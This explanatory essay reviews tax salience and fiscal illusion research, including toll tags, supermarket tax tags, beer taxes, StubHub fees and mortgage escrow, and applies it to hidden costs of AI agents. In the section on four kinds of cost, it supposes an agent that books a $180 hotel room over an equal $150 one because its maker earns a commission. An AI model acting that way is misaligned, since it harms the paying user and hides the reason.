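# Tax salience research and AI systems that hide costs from the people who pay them

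## What is tax salience, and why ask about it for AI systems?

Tax salience is how noticeable a tax is to the person who pays it. Economists and legal scholars study it because two taxes of the same size can affect people differently when one is easier to overlook. Road tolls are a standard example. A driver can pay the same toll in cash or with an electronic tag that deducts it from an account. Amy Finkelstein found in *E-ZTAX* (2009) that drivers who paid electronically were far less aware of what they paid, even when they drove the road regularly.

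Something similar can happen to a person who uses an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as making purchases, as well as giving advice. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, spent a weekend writing code with an agent, partly from his phone. At dinner he glanced at his usage dashboard and found that the session had cost $1,000. The service billed by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and drew on a prepaid balance. Whenever the balance ran out, the service automatically charged his card $1,000 to refill it, without having to ask him.

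Agents can also buy things from third parties. In the United States, the task mode in Google's Gemini assistant can pay by card for users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes a British trial in which an agent paid for nine pizzas directly from a bank account. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some large banks are already telling customers to be careful with such assistants.

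A few more terms come up in both settings:

- Withholding means that the employer takes income tax out of wages before the worker receives them.
- Automatic enrollment means signing people up for a plan by default, for instance a workplace pension, while letting them opt out.
- A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts.
- The payer is whoever bears the cost. An employee who tells an agent to book a flight is a principal, but the payer is the employer who settles the card bill.

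### Buyers and voters

In *Three Essays On Tax Salience*, the law professors Gamage and Shanske (2011) define tax salience as the extent to which taxpayers account for the cost of a tax when they make decisions or judgments, which is stricter than whether they notice it. They hold the size of the tax fixed and look at whether behaviour changes when the same tax is presented in a different form. A shopper buying less because a tax went up is therefore not evidence about salience.

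They also require the mistakes to be mostly in the same direction. Suppose a sales tax is 10%, and half of all shoppers think it is 5% while the other half think it is 15%. Every shopper is wrong, but their average estimate is right, so the tax's salience is not low. Similarly, someone with no idea what a million tokens cost could guess too high as easily as too low, so confusion about AI bills does not by itself show low salience.

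Gamage and Shanske distinguish two kinds of tax salience. Market salience is how much people take a charge into account when they decide what to buy or do. Political salience is how much they take it into account when they judge those who set it. Many writers on tax have assumed that the two rise and fall together.

In most American shops, the price tag leaves out sales tax, and cashiers add it at the till. Shoppers who choose by the tag tend not to account for all of the tax, so its market salience is low. But seeing a separate charge added to the price they expected is annoying, which may keep voters alert to the tax. A European-style value added tax, by contrast, is usually included in the shelf price, so buyers respond to the full amount but may have little idea how much of it is tax.

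In general, market salience falls when buyers underestimate the whole price, and political salience falls when voters underestimate the tax part. People can overlook a tax when they buy something and still resent it when they vote, if the tax comes due after the purchase but before the election. Gamage and Shanske suggest that this may be why the estate tax seems to bother voters so much but change people's planning so little. They expect the two kinds of salience to move in opposite directions more often than not, though they call the evidence on both tentative.

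Market salience carries over easily to AI services, since a user either does or doesn't think about the bill before starting another task. Political salience needs some translation because nobody elects an AI company. The nearest equivalent is how far users hold the company responsible for a charge, by complaining, cutting their budget or moving to a competitor. For example, a shopping agent's maker might collect a commission from the seller, who adds it to the price. As with a value added tax, the buyer sees the full price and can decline to pay it, but can't connect any part of it with the agent's maker.

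### Fiscal illusion from Mill to Buchanan

The worry that people lose track of taxes they do not hand over themselves is much older than the research on salience. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill defined a direct tax as one that a government demands from the person it wants to bear it. The government demands an indirect tax from somebody else, such as a tea importer, and expects the importer to recover the money by charging customers more. An Englishman, Mill wrote, dislikes "not so much the payment, as the act of paying." He may know that there is a shilling of tax in every pound of tea and still not feel it.

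Some reformers concluded that all taxes should be direct, so that voters would see what a war costs them and governments would have to economise. Mill reported this argument with reservations, though Gamage and Shanske quote it in a footnote as if it were simply his own. He thought it had some force but expected it to weaken as the public came to understand who really paid indirect taxes. He also feared that visible taxes might make the public too hostile to taxation. Nearly thirty of the roughly seventy million pounds of British revenue were owed to the state's creditors. A public furious about its tax bill might push the government to default, or to underfund schools and courts while the people who profited from waste kept their share.

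The Italian economist Amilcare Puviani turned the idea into a theory in a 1903 book. Dell'Anno and De Rosa (2013), in *The Relevance of the Theory of Fiscal Illusion*, trace some of it back to Mill but credit Puviani with making it systematic. Puviani called the phenomenon fiscal illusion. De Simone and di Maio (2023) explain in *The Legacy of Puviani's Fiscal Illusion Between Misunderstanding and Late Rediscovery* that he meant people's misconceptions about the taxes they pay and where the money goes. Almost nobody took up the book at first. It became known outside Italy largely through the American economist James Buchanan, who summarised the theory in a 1967 chapter, now online as Econlib's *The Fiscal Illusion*.

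Puviani asked how a ruling class would raise a given revenue with as little resistance as possible. He didn't suppose that rulers planned this. Choosing the least resisted tax each time would produce much the same pattern. He listed many devices that reduce resistance. A government can fold a tax into the price of a good, where buyers gradually forget about it. It can split the burden into many small levies, or choose taxes whose final payer nobody can identify. Some devices rely more on the taxpayer's mood than on arithmetic, such as taxing an inheritance when an unexpected fortune arrives.

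This was a theory for a country where few people had any say in government. By De Simone and di Maio's count, under a fifth of Italian men aged 25 and over voted in 1900, and no women did. Buchanan applied the theory to democracies and dropped the question of motive, asking only how the way a tax is collected affects taxpayers' perception of its cost. He also distinguished ignorance, which is having an incomplete picture, from illusion, which is having a false one, although both may lead taxpayers to act the same way.

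Buchanan saw withholding as an almost classic case of fiscal illusion, because workers never hold the money and so don't feel they are parting with it. But he thought that illusions could also make taxes feel heavier than they are. Before withholding, Americans paid a whole year's income tax each spring, and he suspected that this made government look more expensive than it was. His ideal was closer to paying off a car in instalments, with payments small enough to be convenient and regular enough to stay in mind.

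Fiscal illusion now refers to the hypothesis that voters misjudge what government costs them because of the way it collects taxes. Buchanan and his co-authors also argued that governments exploit this error and grow larger than informed citizens would want, a much stronger claim for which good evidence has been hard to find. Buchanan himself noticed facts that did not fit Puviani's account of governments' aims. In 1964, for example, the United States made it easier to spread a windfall over several years for tax purposes, whereas a government trying to obscure the burden would rather tax the windfall in the year people receive it, when they feel lucky. Gamage and Shanske avoid the terms "fiscal illusion" and "hidden taxes" because they consider both loaded.

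### Four kinds of cost

An AI system can make at least four kinds of cost hard to see.

One hidden cost is the system's own charges. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents can need five to thirty times more tokens per task than an ordinary chatbot exchange. Users watch very little of the work that consumes those tokens. Jenkins thought a lot of his money went on the agent's own mistakes. In a survey by the security company WitnessAI, 68% of American companies said at least some of their AI projects had run over budget in the past year. This is weak evidence about salience, since a company can watch every dollar and still forecast badly, but it shows that AI bills often come as a surprise.

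Another cost is the money the system spends for someone, like the price of the pizzas. It usually appears as one line among many on a statement.

An AI system may also accept worse terms for its user because its maker or a seller gains. Suppose an agent books a hotel room for $180 when an equally good one across the street costs $150, because the maker earns a commission on the more expensive room. The guest's statement shows the $180 charge, but not that the guest paid $30 more than necessary.

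The last group is nonmonetary tradeoffs, such as added risk or lost options. An agent might save $20 by buying a ticket that the traveller can't change, or get a discount by giving the seller a phone number. Such tradeoffs may even make the statement look better.

Tax research applies most directly to the system's own charges and the money it spends, because both produce an amount that somebody could check. A person can notice a worse deal only if they know what the system passed over. A lost option, such as the ability to change a trip's date, doesn't appear on a bill, and the payer may learn of it only when they need to move the trip by a day.

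### Concealed, unnoticed or unwatched

It also matters why the payer doesn't see a cost. A company conceals a cost if the payer couldn't find it by looking, as with the hotel commission when nobody mentions it. In other cases the information is available but the payer doesn't take it in. Most payslips list the tax withheld, for example, but most workers look at their take-home pay. Sometimes the payer has chosen not to watch. Jenkins had a dashboard but had set the balance to refill without asking him.

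In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone failed to notice a cost or chose not to watch it. Most drivers presumably get a toll tag to save time and never consider that they might lose track of the toll. Jenkins chose to skip the payment prompts, but it is less clear that he chose to spend $1,000 in a weekend. Many of his staff run into spending limits and have to ask for approval, but he had no limit, and his reaction to the total was "Wow, I just got here quickly." He agreed to automatic refills, but the arrangement didn't specify whether he meant the next one, ten, or any number.

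The remedy depends on why people don't notice a cost. Disclosure helps when the cost is concealed, but it does little when people can already see the cost and overlook it. In that case the presentation needs to change, perhaps by showing a running total on the screen where the work happens. A person who has deliberately stopped watching may want neither remedy. An agent that asked about every cent would defeat the purpose of having one, so a spending cap would probably serve that person better.

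This raises two questions. The first is whether making payment easier weakens accountability and consent. People who no longer notice a charge may be less able to hold whoever sets it accountable, and it is not obvious that their silence still counts as agreement. The second is when an AI system should keep a cost visible even though nobody has asked to see it.

Few studies have examined either question in AI systems directly, so the link between the two fields is mostly inferred. People overlook tolls and sales taxes under certain conditions, and AI agents recreate some of those conditions, so people may also overlook what agents cost them. The second premise looks fairly solid, since a balance that refills automatically works much like a toll account. The conclusion is less certain, because a customer can leave an AI company far more easily than a resident can leave a government, and software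 can show a user the running cost within seconds, which no tax office does. The findings are hard to generalize even within taxation, and coding agents resemble toll roads much less than income tax does. Finkelstein left open whether her results on tolls hold for other taxes, and Gamage and Shanske concluded from their review that nobody could yet predict with any confidence how a given tax design would change what taxpayers notice.

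## Do people buy more when part of the price is hard to see?

People usually buy more when part of the price is hard to see. In the best-known test, reported in *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft added a second price tag to about 750 products at a supermarket in a Northern California suburb in early 2006. The store's own tags left out the 7.375% local sales tax. The new tags, placed just below them, showed the pre-tax price, the tax and the total. They did not change the price customers paid.

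The chain's managers expected the tags to hurt sales. They limited the experiment to three weeks and excluded the best-selling product groups, so the economists put the tags on cosmetics, hair care accessories and deodorants.

Sales of the tagged products fell by 1.30 units a week in the average category, such as lipsticks or roll-on deodorants. Sales of untagged toiletries in the same aisles rose by 0.84 units. At two similar shops nearby that didn't change their tags, sales of the two groups of products changed by almost the same amount. After subtracting these other changes, Chetty and colleagues estimated that the tags reduced sales by 2.2 units a week from a base of 29, or 7.6%.

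Most shoppers already knew about the tax, but it seems they didn't think about it while choosing a deodorant until the tags reminded them. Of 91 customers questioned on their way into the shop, three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer correctly classified seven out of eight products as taxable or not. Sales also recovered once the tags came down, which is hard to explain if customers had learned about the tax from the tags.

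The experiment covered one shop for three weeks, and Chetty and colleagues couldn't rule out that the 750 extra tags discouraged some people from shopping in the aisle for reasons unrelated to tax. They also pretended that the experiment had happened in other weeks, in other shops or to other products. About 7% of these imaginary experiments showed a fall in quantity sold at least as large as the real one, so the result is fairly, but not extremely, unlikely to be chance.

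### Putting a number on attention

Chetty and colleagues summarise inattention with an attention parameter, θ (theta), which is the response to a hard-to-see charge divided by the response to an equal, fully visible price change. If θ is 1, people treat the charge like any other part of the price, and if it is 0, they ignore it.

To get θ from the supermarket data, they compared the actual fall in purchases with the fall they would expect if every customer had been ignoring the tax. In that case, showing the tax on the tags would have had the same effect as a 7.375% price rise. They estimated a price elasticity of 1.59 for these products, so a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 1.59%, and a 7.375% rise would cut them by about 11.7%. Purchases actually fell by 7.6%, which is about 65% of that, so customers had been ignoring about 65% of the tax, and θ was 0.35.

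Suppose a shop sells 1,000 bottles of shampoo a week at $10 each, without any tax, and the elasticity is 1.6. The state then introduces a 7% sales tax, which cashiers add at the till, so every buyer now pays $10.70.

| θ | Tax that shoppers act on | Bottles sold per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 cents | 888 |
| 0.35 | 24.5 cents | 961 |
| 0 | nothing | 1,000 |

With full attention to the tax, sales fall by 1.6 × 7%, or 11.2%. At a θ of 0.35, they fall by only about 3.9%, so the shop sells 73 more bottles than it would with full attention.

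The estimate of 0.35 is rough. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, later calculated an approximate standard error of 0.18, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The estimate is also an average, and how attention varies among shoppers matters a lot. A θ of 0.35 could mean that everyone reacts to about a third of the tax, or that about a third of shoppers react to all of it and the rest to none.

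Ignoring a tax can be reasonable, because the loss may be too small for many people to bother with the arithmetic. In an example from Chetty and colleagues, someone who spends $1,000 on a good with a price elasticity of 1 and ignores a 10% sales tax on it ends up only about $5 worse off than if they had adjusted their purchases perfectly.

### Thirty years of beer taxes

Chetty and colleagues also studied beer purchases to see whether the effect lasts longer than three weeks. American states charge beer wholesalers an excise tax, which ends up in the price on the shelf or menu, and also levy a sales tax, which usually appears only at the till. Between 1970 and 2003, states changed their beer excise taxes 131 times and their sales taxes 153 times, so the economists could compare how much beer people bought after each kind of change.

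In the simplest comparison, an excise tax increase that raised the price by 1% cut beer consumption by 0.87%, while an equivalent sales tax increase cut it by 0.20%. The sales tax effect was even smaller after controlling for incomes, unemployment and alcohol laws. The gap between the two taxes was still there three years after a tax change.

Sales tax applies to about 40% of consumer spending, so it makes many other things more expensive too and gives people less reason to switch away from beer. Chetty and colleagues scaled up the sales tax effect to correct for this. They also looked separately at states that exempt all food from sales tax, where the tax makes beer more expensive relative to food. The gap remained in both cases. Averaging their estimates gave a θ of 0.06.

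That number is much less reliable than the direction of the effect. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones approximate its standard error as 0.67, so on its own it is compatible with anything from total neglect to full attention. States also don't change taxes at random. The beer data are useful mainly because their weaknesses differ from those of the supermarket experiment. Nobody added unfamiliar tags, and people had decades to get used to the taxes.

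### What inattention costs

A tax does damage beyond the money it collects when it puts people off buying things they would have been happy to buy at the untaxed price. The shopper goes without the shampoo and the government gets nothing. Economists call this loss the efficiency cost, or excess burden. For a small new tax, the formula of Chetty and colleagues comes to

efficiency cost ≈ ½ × b × (θt)²

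Here t is the tax per item and b is the number of purchases lost for each dollar added to the visible price. In the shampoo example, t is $0.70 and b is 160. With full attention, the efficiency cost is $39.20 a week. At a θ of 0.35 it is $4.80, because the cost is proportional to the square of θ. The cost is zero if everybody ignores the tax, and the welfare case for low-salience taxes starts from this result.

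This simple version assumes that sellers don't change their pre-tax price, that the purchase is a small part of the buyer's budget, and that people choose well when they can see the full price. The second assumption fails for something like a car. A buyer who overlooks the tax may choose the same car they would have bought without it, and then have to spend less on food. Car sales don't change, but the buyer is worse off than if they had planned for the tax and bought a slightly cheaper car. In Chetty and colleagues' more general formula, which covers this case, a completely ignored tax can still have an efficiency cost.

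Inattention also affects who ends up paying a tax. Normally, a tax drives some customers away, and sellers cut their prices to win them back. If few customers react, sellers have little reason to cut prices, and buyers bear more of the tax. That argument assumes a competitive market. Kroft, Laliberté and colleagues (2020), in *Salience and Taxation with Imperfect Competition*, found that the effect of salience on who bears a tax also depends on market structure.

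### When some people notice and others don't

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones showed that the efficiency cost can be much larger if attention varies from person to person. For example, a shopper who would pay up to $10.60 for the $10 shampoo might remember the tax and leave the bottle on the shelf, while another who would pay only $10.10 forgets the tax and buys it. The bottle then goes to the person who values it less. That can't happen if everyone ignores the same share of the tax, because the buyers are then always the people who value the product most.

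Their version of the formula, again with fixed pre-tax prices, is

efficiency cost ≈ ½ × b × t² × (m² + v)

where m is the average θ and v is its variance, among shoppers who are close to indifferent about buying. Suppose the average is 0.25. If everyone has that θ, the shampoo tax has an efficiency cost of $2.45 a week. If a quarter of shoppers pay full attention and the rest pay none, the average is the same but the cost is $9.80.

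Sales figures can show how strongly shoppers respond to a tax on average, but not how much that response varies from person to person. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones therefore ran an online shopping experiment and analysed the choices of 2,998 Americans. Each participant saw twenty household products and used a slider to give the highest tag price at which they would buy each one. At first, some participants faced no tax, some faced the ordinary sales tax of their home city, and some faced triple that tax. The instructions stated which of these applied but not the rate. Everyone then priced the same products again with no tax.

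The difference between a person's two prices shows how much of the tax they took into account, which is θ. Someone who would pay $10.70 without tax and names a tag price of $10 with a 7% tax has a θ of 1. Someone who names $10.70 both times has a θ of 0. The choices had real consequences because some participants received a $20 budget, had one of their decisions carried out, and had the product shipped to their home.

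The average θ was 0.25 under ordinary taxes, close to the supermarket estimate and with a standard error about half as large. As in California, ignorance of the tax rate wasn't the main reason θ was low. Slightly over half of the participants knew their local rate exactly, and the average guess was 7.05%, against a true average of 7.32%.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones measured the variation by asking people afterwards whether they would have chosen higher tag prices if there had been no tax in the first round. Under ordinary taxes, 38% said no, and their average θ was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another 56% said "maybe a little" and averaged 0.44. The 6% who said yes averaged about 1. From these differences, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones calculated that the variance of θ was at least 0.13, which makes the efficiency cost at least three times the estimate based on the average alone.

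The answers also suggest that many people who ignore a tax know they do. In the previous section's terms, they may be closer to not watching than to not noticing. But people who say, when asked, that they ignore a tax may not have decided beforehand to ignore it.

Participants in the experiment named a maximum price on a slider, which is unlike ordinary shopping, although Taubinsky got similar results in a later experiment with simple offers to accept or refuse. The main analysis also leaves out the 29% of participants who misunderstood which tax applied. Including them lowers the average θ to about 0.11, so the estimate depends a good deal on who is included.

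### Do larger charges get more attention?

In the group with triple taxes, the average θ rose to 0.48. People also gave somewhat more attention to the tax on products they valued at $5 or more than on products they valued at less. Both findings fit the idea that people focus their attention on charges large enough to matter to them.

This makes raising a hidden tax more harmful than it looks, because shoppers who start paying attention react to both the increase and the part of the old tax they had been ignoring. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones calculated that the efficiency cost of tripling the tax would be more than four times what one would predict with a constant θ of 0.25.

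Naomi Feldman, Jacob Goldin and Tatiana Homonoff had looked for the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with 227 Princeton students, who faced sales taxes of 8% or 22%. They found no statistically significant difference in attention between the two rates. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones compared the two experiments by dividing the share of the smaller tax that people ignored by the share of the larger tax that they ignored. A ratio above 1 means the larger tax got more attention. The ratio was 0.4 in the student experiment (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.86) and 1.42 in the larger experiment (1.08 to 1.77). So the student experiment was probably too small to settle the question.

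Even the larger experiment shows only how people react to an unusual tax in the first few minutes. The surprise of a tripled tax may attract attention that would later fade. But people might also need time to change their habits, in which case attention would grow.

If the pattern carries over to AI services, a bill made up of thousands of tiny token charges should get less attention than a single charge for the same total. This is an inference from experiments on shampoo and cleaning products, and none of those experiments involved AI.

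### Ticket fees on StubHub

Companies hide parts of their own prices too, and the largest experiment here comes from StubHub, an event ticket resale website. Its buyers paid a fee of about 15% on top of the ticket price, plus any delivery charge. For about ten days in August 2015, the site showed half of its visitors the full price from the start. The other half saw the price without fees until they reached the checkout page. Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed the behaviour of several million visitors in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2018).

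Visitors who saw the fees late were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and StubHub's revenue from them was about 21% higher. When the fees appeared at the final step, these visitors were 45% less likely to complete the purchase than visitors who had seen the full price all along. But so many more of them reached that step that StubHub still earned more from them. Fewer than a quarter went back from the checkout to look for cheaper seats.

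Showing fees late also led people to buy better tickets. Buyers who saw the fees late spent 5.4% more on average and were more likely to choose the first few rows. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so hiding it makes the price gap between them look smaller. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to people choosing better tickets. The supermarket study couldn't really examine this, and neither could the beer study, which measured how much people drank but not the quality of the beer.

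Showing fees late raised the site's revenue by 15% even among visitors with at least ten earlier visits, compared with about 22% among newcomers. After the experiment, StubHub switched everyone to late fees. Blake and colleagues then found no difference in spending between people who had already seen late fees during the experiment and people seeing them for the first time. If people learned from experience, the first group should have spent less.

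This isn't conclusive, because frequent visitors may differ from newcomers in other ways, such as income. Experience might not help much even if it teaches people to expect a fee, since they still have to work out the fee for every ticket they compare. Visitors who saw the fees late were about twice as likely to look at three or more listings, which suggests that comparing prices was harder for them.

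The main comparison is more convincing because StubHub assigned visitors at random, but it still has some weaknesses. The site identified browsers rather than people, so somebody who switched from a phone to a laptop could have seen both versions. The two groups were also competing for the same seats. If showing fees late merely made people buy sooner, they could have left fewer good tickets for everyone else, which would exaggerate the effect.

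An earlier StubHub experiment avoids both problems. In 2012 the company chose 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches at random and showed the full price from the start only for those. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches, though with so few matches the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Neither experiment gives a θ that can be compared with the supermarket's 0.35. To estimate one, Blake and colleagues would have needed to know how the same visitors respond to an equal rise in the visible price.

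### Air fares and electricity bills

Since 2012 the US Department of Transportation has required airlines to include mandatory taxes and fees in the fares they advertise. The economists Sebastien Bradley and Naomi Feldman found that after the change, passengers bore less of the ticket taxes and demand fell on more heavily taxed itineraries. This roughly matches the argument about sellers, since airlines have a reason to absorb some of a tax once travellers react to it. The study covers a whole industry over a longer period than any of the shop experiments. But the rule applied to all airlines at once, so Bradley and Feldman had to compare itineraries with high and low taxes, and anything else that affected the highly taxed ones around 2012 could distort the results.

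In all of these cases the buyer sees the total before paying, but people who pay automatically don't have to look at the bill. Steven Sexton compared electricity customers' consumption before and after they signed up for automatic bill payment, and found that households used about 4% more afterwards, even though the price was as easy to look up as before.

Of the studies here, this one is closest to Branden Jenkins's self-refilling AI balance. It is harder to interpret than the StubHub experiment because customers chose whether and when to sign up. A family that gets a pay rise might stop worrying about bills, sign up, and buy a second freezer in the same month. Comparing each household with its own past doesn't remove that problem.

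### Rules against late fees

StubHub's results help explain why not all companies voluntarily include fees in the prices they show first. A site that does looks more expensive than competitors that add fees later, even if its total prices are no higher, and it may lose sales to them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, originally proposed a rule on fees for the whole economy. But the final rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, such as hotels and holiday rentals. The commissioners approved it by four votes to one, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging*. Businesses in those two industries must clearly show the total price whenever they show a price, and they must not misrepresent what a fee is for.

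The FTC's rule took effect on 12 May 2025, with penalties that can exceed $53,000 per violation (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2025). The administration had changed by then, but the FTC kept the rule. Fox Rothschild (2025) quotes the agency presenting it as a way to carry out President Trump's executive order on live entertainment.

In April 2026, the FTC announced that StubHub would pay $10 million to settle allegations that it had broken the rule (Regulatory Oversight, 2026).

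The rule does not cover AI services, and extending it to them would be awkward. A ticket seller knows the full price before the buyer picks a seat, but the bill for an AI agent depends on how much work the task takes, so there may be no total to show at the start.

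## Do those who set a charge raise it when payers stop noticing?

American toll authorities raised tolls faster once drivers could pay electronically. Finkelstein collected toll histories for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, covering an average of fifty years each. She estimated that tolls ended up 20 to 40% higher than they would have been if everyone had kept paying cash.

When the prepaid balance linked to an electronic toll tag runs low, often below $10, the operator charges the driver's card to top it up. Finkelstein noted in a 2007 draft of the study that the card statement shows the top-up but not the individual tolls.

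All 123 facilities were publicly owned and already charging tolls in 1985, before electronic collection reached the United States. Of these, 87 adopted it at different times between 1987 and 2005, so Finkelstein could compare toll changes at facilities that had electronic collection with changes in the same year at facilities that didn't.

Authorities rarely change tolls. In an average year, fewer than 8% of facilities raised theirs, and tolls grew by 2%, well below inflation. Under electronic collection, tolls grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 2.7). The increases were about as large as before, but they came almost twice as often.

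Drivers switch to tags gradually, and tags take about 14 years to reach a stable share of roughly 60% of tolls. The 20 to 40% figure refers to that point. It summarizes several estimates in round numbers, from 17% in the main specification to 38% among facilities that never gave tag users a discount. Tolls rose roughly in step with the spread of tags, but Finkelstein couldn't statistically distinguish this pattern from a steady upward trend after adoption.

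Cash tolls rose too, presumably because charging tag users more than cash users would have discouraged drivers from using the tag. So if inattention explains the increase, drivers who paid cash were charged more because tag users noticed the toll less.

### What drivers thought they were paying

In May 2007, Finkelstein surveyed 214 people at an antiques show in Brimfield, Massachusetts, who had driven there on the Massachusetts Turnpike that day. Of those who had paid electronically, 62% said they didn't know the toll and guessed only when the interviewer pressed them, as did 2% of those who had paid cash. In the end, 85% of the electronic payers got the toll wrong, compared with 31% of the cash payers.

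In a 2004 telephone survey of New Jersey drivers who regularly crossed the Hudson River to New York, 83% of the electronic payers who named a figure for the toll got it wrong, compared with 40% of the cash payers.

Electronic payers who misjudged the toll tended to guess too high. On the Massachusetts Turnpike, they overestimated it by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. Cash payers who were wrong overestimated by 16 cents. On the Hudson crossings, the average error was 40 cents too high for electronic payers and 10 cents too low for cash payers.

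This fits poorly with the usual version of fiscal illusion, in which people think government costs them less than it does. But an authority considering a toll increase cares mostly about whether drivers will notice it. Suppose a driver believes that a $1 toll is $2. If the authority raises the toll to $1.25 and the driver still believes it is $2, the driver has no new reason to take another road or complain.

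Drivers who choose a tag may already care less about money. Adjusting for age, sex, education, local income and the value of the driver's car barely changed the gap in Massachusetts, so this difference is less likely to explain all of it. The surveys also asked about tolls after the trip, so they don't directly measure what drivers had in mind when they chose a route or voted.

### Why a toll authority might react

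Finkelstein models an authority that wants revenue but also wants to avoid trouble with voters. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the toll t that maximises

λ × t × Q(p + d) − (1 − λ) × f × C(v)

The first part is revenue. Q is the number of trips, which depends on the other costs of driving, p, and on d, the toll people have in mind when deciding whether to drive. The second part is the political cost, C, which depends on v, the toll people have in mind when voting. The factor f is larger in election years, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the authority cares about revenue relative to politics.

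Market salience concerns d and political salience concerns v. Electronic collection can raise or lower either one. If drivers hear that the toll has gone up but not by how much, they may overestimate the increase, drive less and complain more. The authority would then have a reason to keep tolls low. Drivers could also ignore the toll while driving but still be furious about it when they vote. The model therefore doesn't predict whether tolls will rise or fall.

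Tolls can rise even when nobody is fooled. In one version of the argument in Finkelstein's 2007 draft, drivers don't see the toll but form accurate expectations about it. Because they won't react to any particular increase, the authority is tempted to raise the toll. Drivers expect this, but the toll still ends up higher than it would if the authority could commit to a toll in advance.

In the data, both restraints on the authority seem to have weakened. At the 33 facilities where Finkelstein could study traffic, a 10% toll increase reduced traffic by about 0.6% under cash collection. That response shrank by about a tenth of its original size for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of tolls paid by tag. At that rate, the response would disappear before half of the tolls were electronic.

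Under cash collection, toll increases were about 75% lower in state election years than in other years. Under electronic collection, there was no sign of this dip. The change is statistically clear only for years when voters elected a legislature but not a governor.

The political explanation is probably more important, though the evidence for it is patchy. Traffic hardly responded to tolls even when everyone paid cash, so an authority that only wanted revenue would already have charged much more. Something other than the risk of losing traffic was holding tolls down, and fear of voters is an obvious candidate.

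### Other explanations for the higher tolls

Tags also save time, and drivers who no longer have to queue may be willing to pay a higher toll. This is the most serious rival explanation, since the time drivers spent queuing and paying was worth about 15% of toll revenue under cash collection. Tags saved more stops on some roads than on others. In 1985 someone driving the length of the Garden State Parkway had to pay eleven times, compared with twice on the New Jersey Turnpike. If authorities were charging for the convenience, tolls should have risen most where tags saved the most stops, but Finkelstein found weak evidence of the opposite. She also looked at 40 bridges and tunnels that had switched from collecting tolls in both directions to collecting them in one, which halved the number of stops, and found little sign that tolls rose as a result.

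Electronic collection is also cheaper to run, but the saving doesn't depend on how high the toll is. It therefore gives an authority no reason to charge more, and one that needs a fixed amount of money could charge less. Authorities have to pay to install the equipment, though they recover that cost within a few years. They might use it as an excuse for one increase, but hardly for years of them. Tags also didn't make it much easier to change the price, because authorities still had to change the cash toll.

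Controlling for construction projects at 115 of the facilities made no difference, which suggests that authorities weren't just adopting tags when they were about to raise tolls anyway, for example to pay for a wider road. Traffic, revenue and tolls also showed no unusual changes in the five years before adoption, though they might have if congestion or a shortage of money had led authorities both to adopt tags and to raise tolls.

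Finkelstein also checked whether tolls rose less where the authority automatically sent drivers a monthly statement than where drivers had to ask for one. She found no difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one. Better evidence would be useful, because an itemised statement is an obvious remedy for inattention.

It isn't clear that drivers were worse off overall. Local laws generally require authorities to spend toll revenue on the road or bridge itself, but Finkelstein couldn't tell how much paid for improvements and how much for extra staff or higher salaries.

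### Property tax inside the mortgage payment

Drivers' reactions to tolls are hard to separate from those of voters. A study of American property tax comes closer to isolating voters' reactions. Most homeowners pay the tax with one or two large cheques a year, but about half of those with a mortgage pay through escrow. The company that handles the mortgage adds the tax and insurance to the monthly bill, then passes the tax on to the local government.

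In *The Hated Property Tax*, Cabral and Hoxby (2012) argue that escrow should affect how people vote but not which house they buy. Lenders count property tax when they decide how much someone can borrow, so every buyer faces it at that point. Buyers also rarely learn whether they will have escrow until they are about to sign.

A survey of 2,000 homeowners in nine Ohio counties, whose actual tax bills were already known, tested whether escrow makes the tax less noticeable. About half replied. After adjusting for differences between the homes and neighbourhoods, homeowners with escrow were off by $868 more on average than those without it, but they didn't systematically guess too high or too low. This result differs from that of the toll surveys, and neither fits the idea that people underestimate taxes they don't notice.

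Taxes could rise even if voters are right on average about their tax bills. Cabral and Hoxby point out that officials often decide which proposal goes on the ballot, and voters can only accept or reject it. Voters who are unsure of their tax bill find it harder to recognise an excessive proposal, so if officials want more revenue than the typical voter does, they can get closer to the amount they want.

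Using 2000 census data for small neighbourhoods, Cabral and Hoxby estimated that annual property tax rates are 0.3 percentage points higher where the share of mortgage holders with escrow is ten percentage points higher. (The abstract of their 2015 revision mistakenly describes a decrease.) The average rate was 1.15% of a home's value, so the tax on a $200,000 house would rise from $2,300 to about $2,900. They got similar results for 1980 and 1990.

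The same increase in escrow was associated with 0.76 fewer types of legal limit on property taxes, compared with an average of 2.76 per state. Voters have often imposed such limits in "tax revolts" like California's Proposition 13. In polls from 1972 and 2005, about 38% of adults called property tax the worst tax, more than chose any other. Yet people also tended to say it gave them the best value for money. This combination fits Mill's remark about the act of paying, although rising house prices and unfair valuations could also explain some of the hostility.

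The estimated effect on tax rates is much less certain than the survey findings. A simple comparison of neighbourhoods, with the same control variables, gives an effect less than a tenth as large, about $50 a year on the $200,000 house. To get the larger figure, Cabral and Hoxby used only the differences in escrow predicted by which banks had local branches. Some banks can add escrow cheaply because they run large national businesses that collect mortgage payments. Cabral and Hoxby counted only banks that do most of their business in other states, since these are unlikely to have built a national operation to suit one county's taxes.

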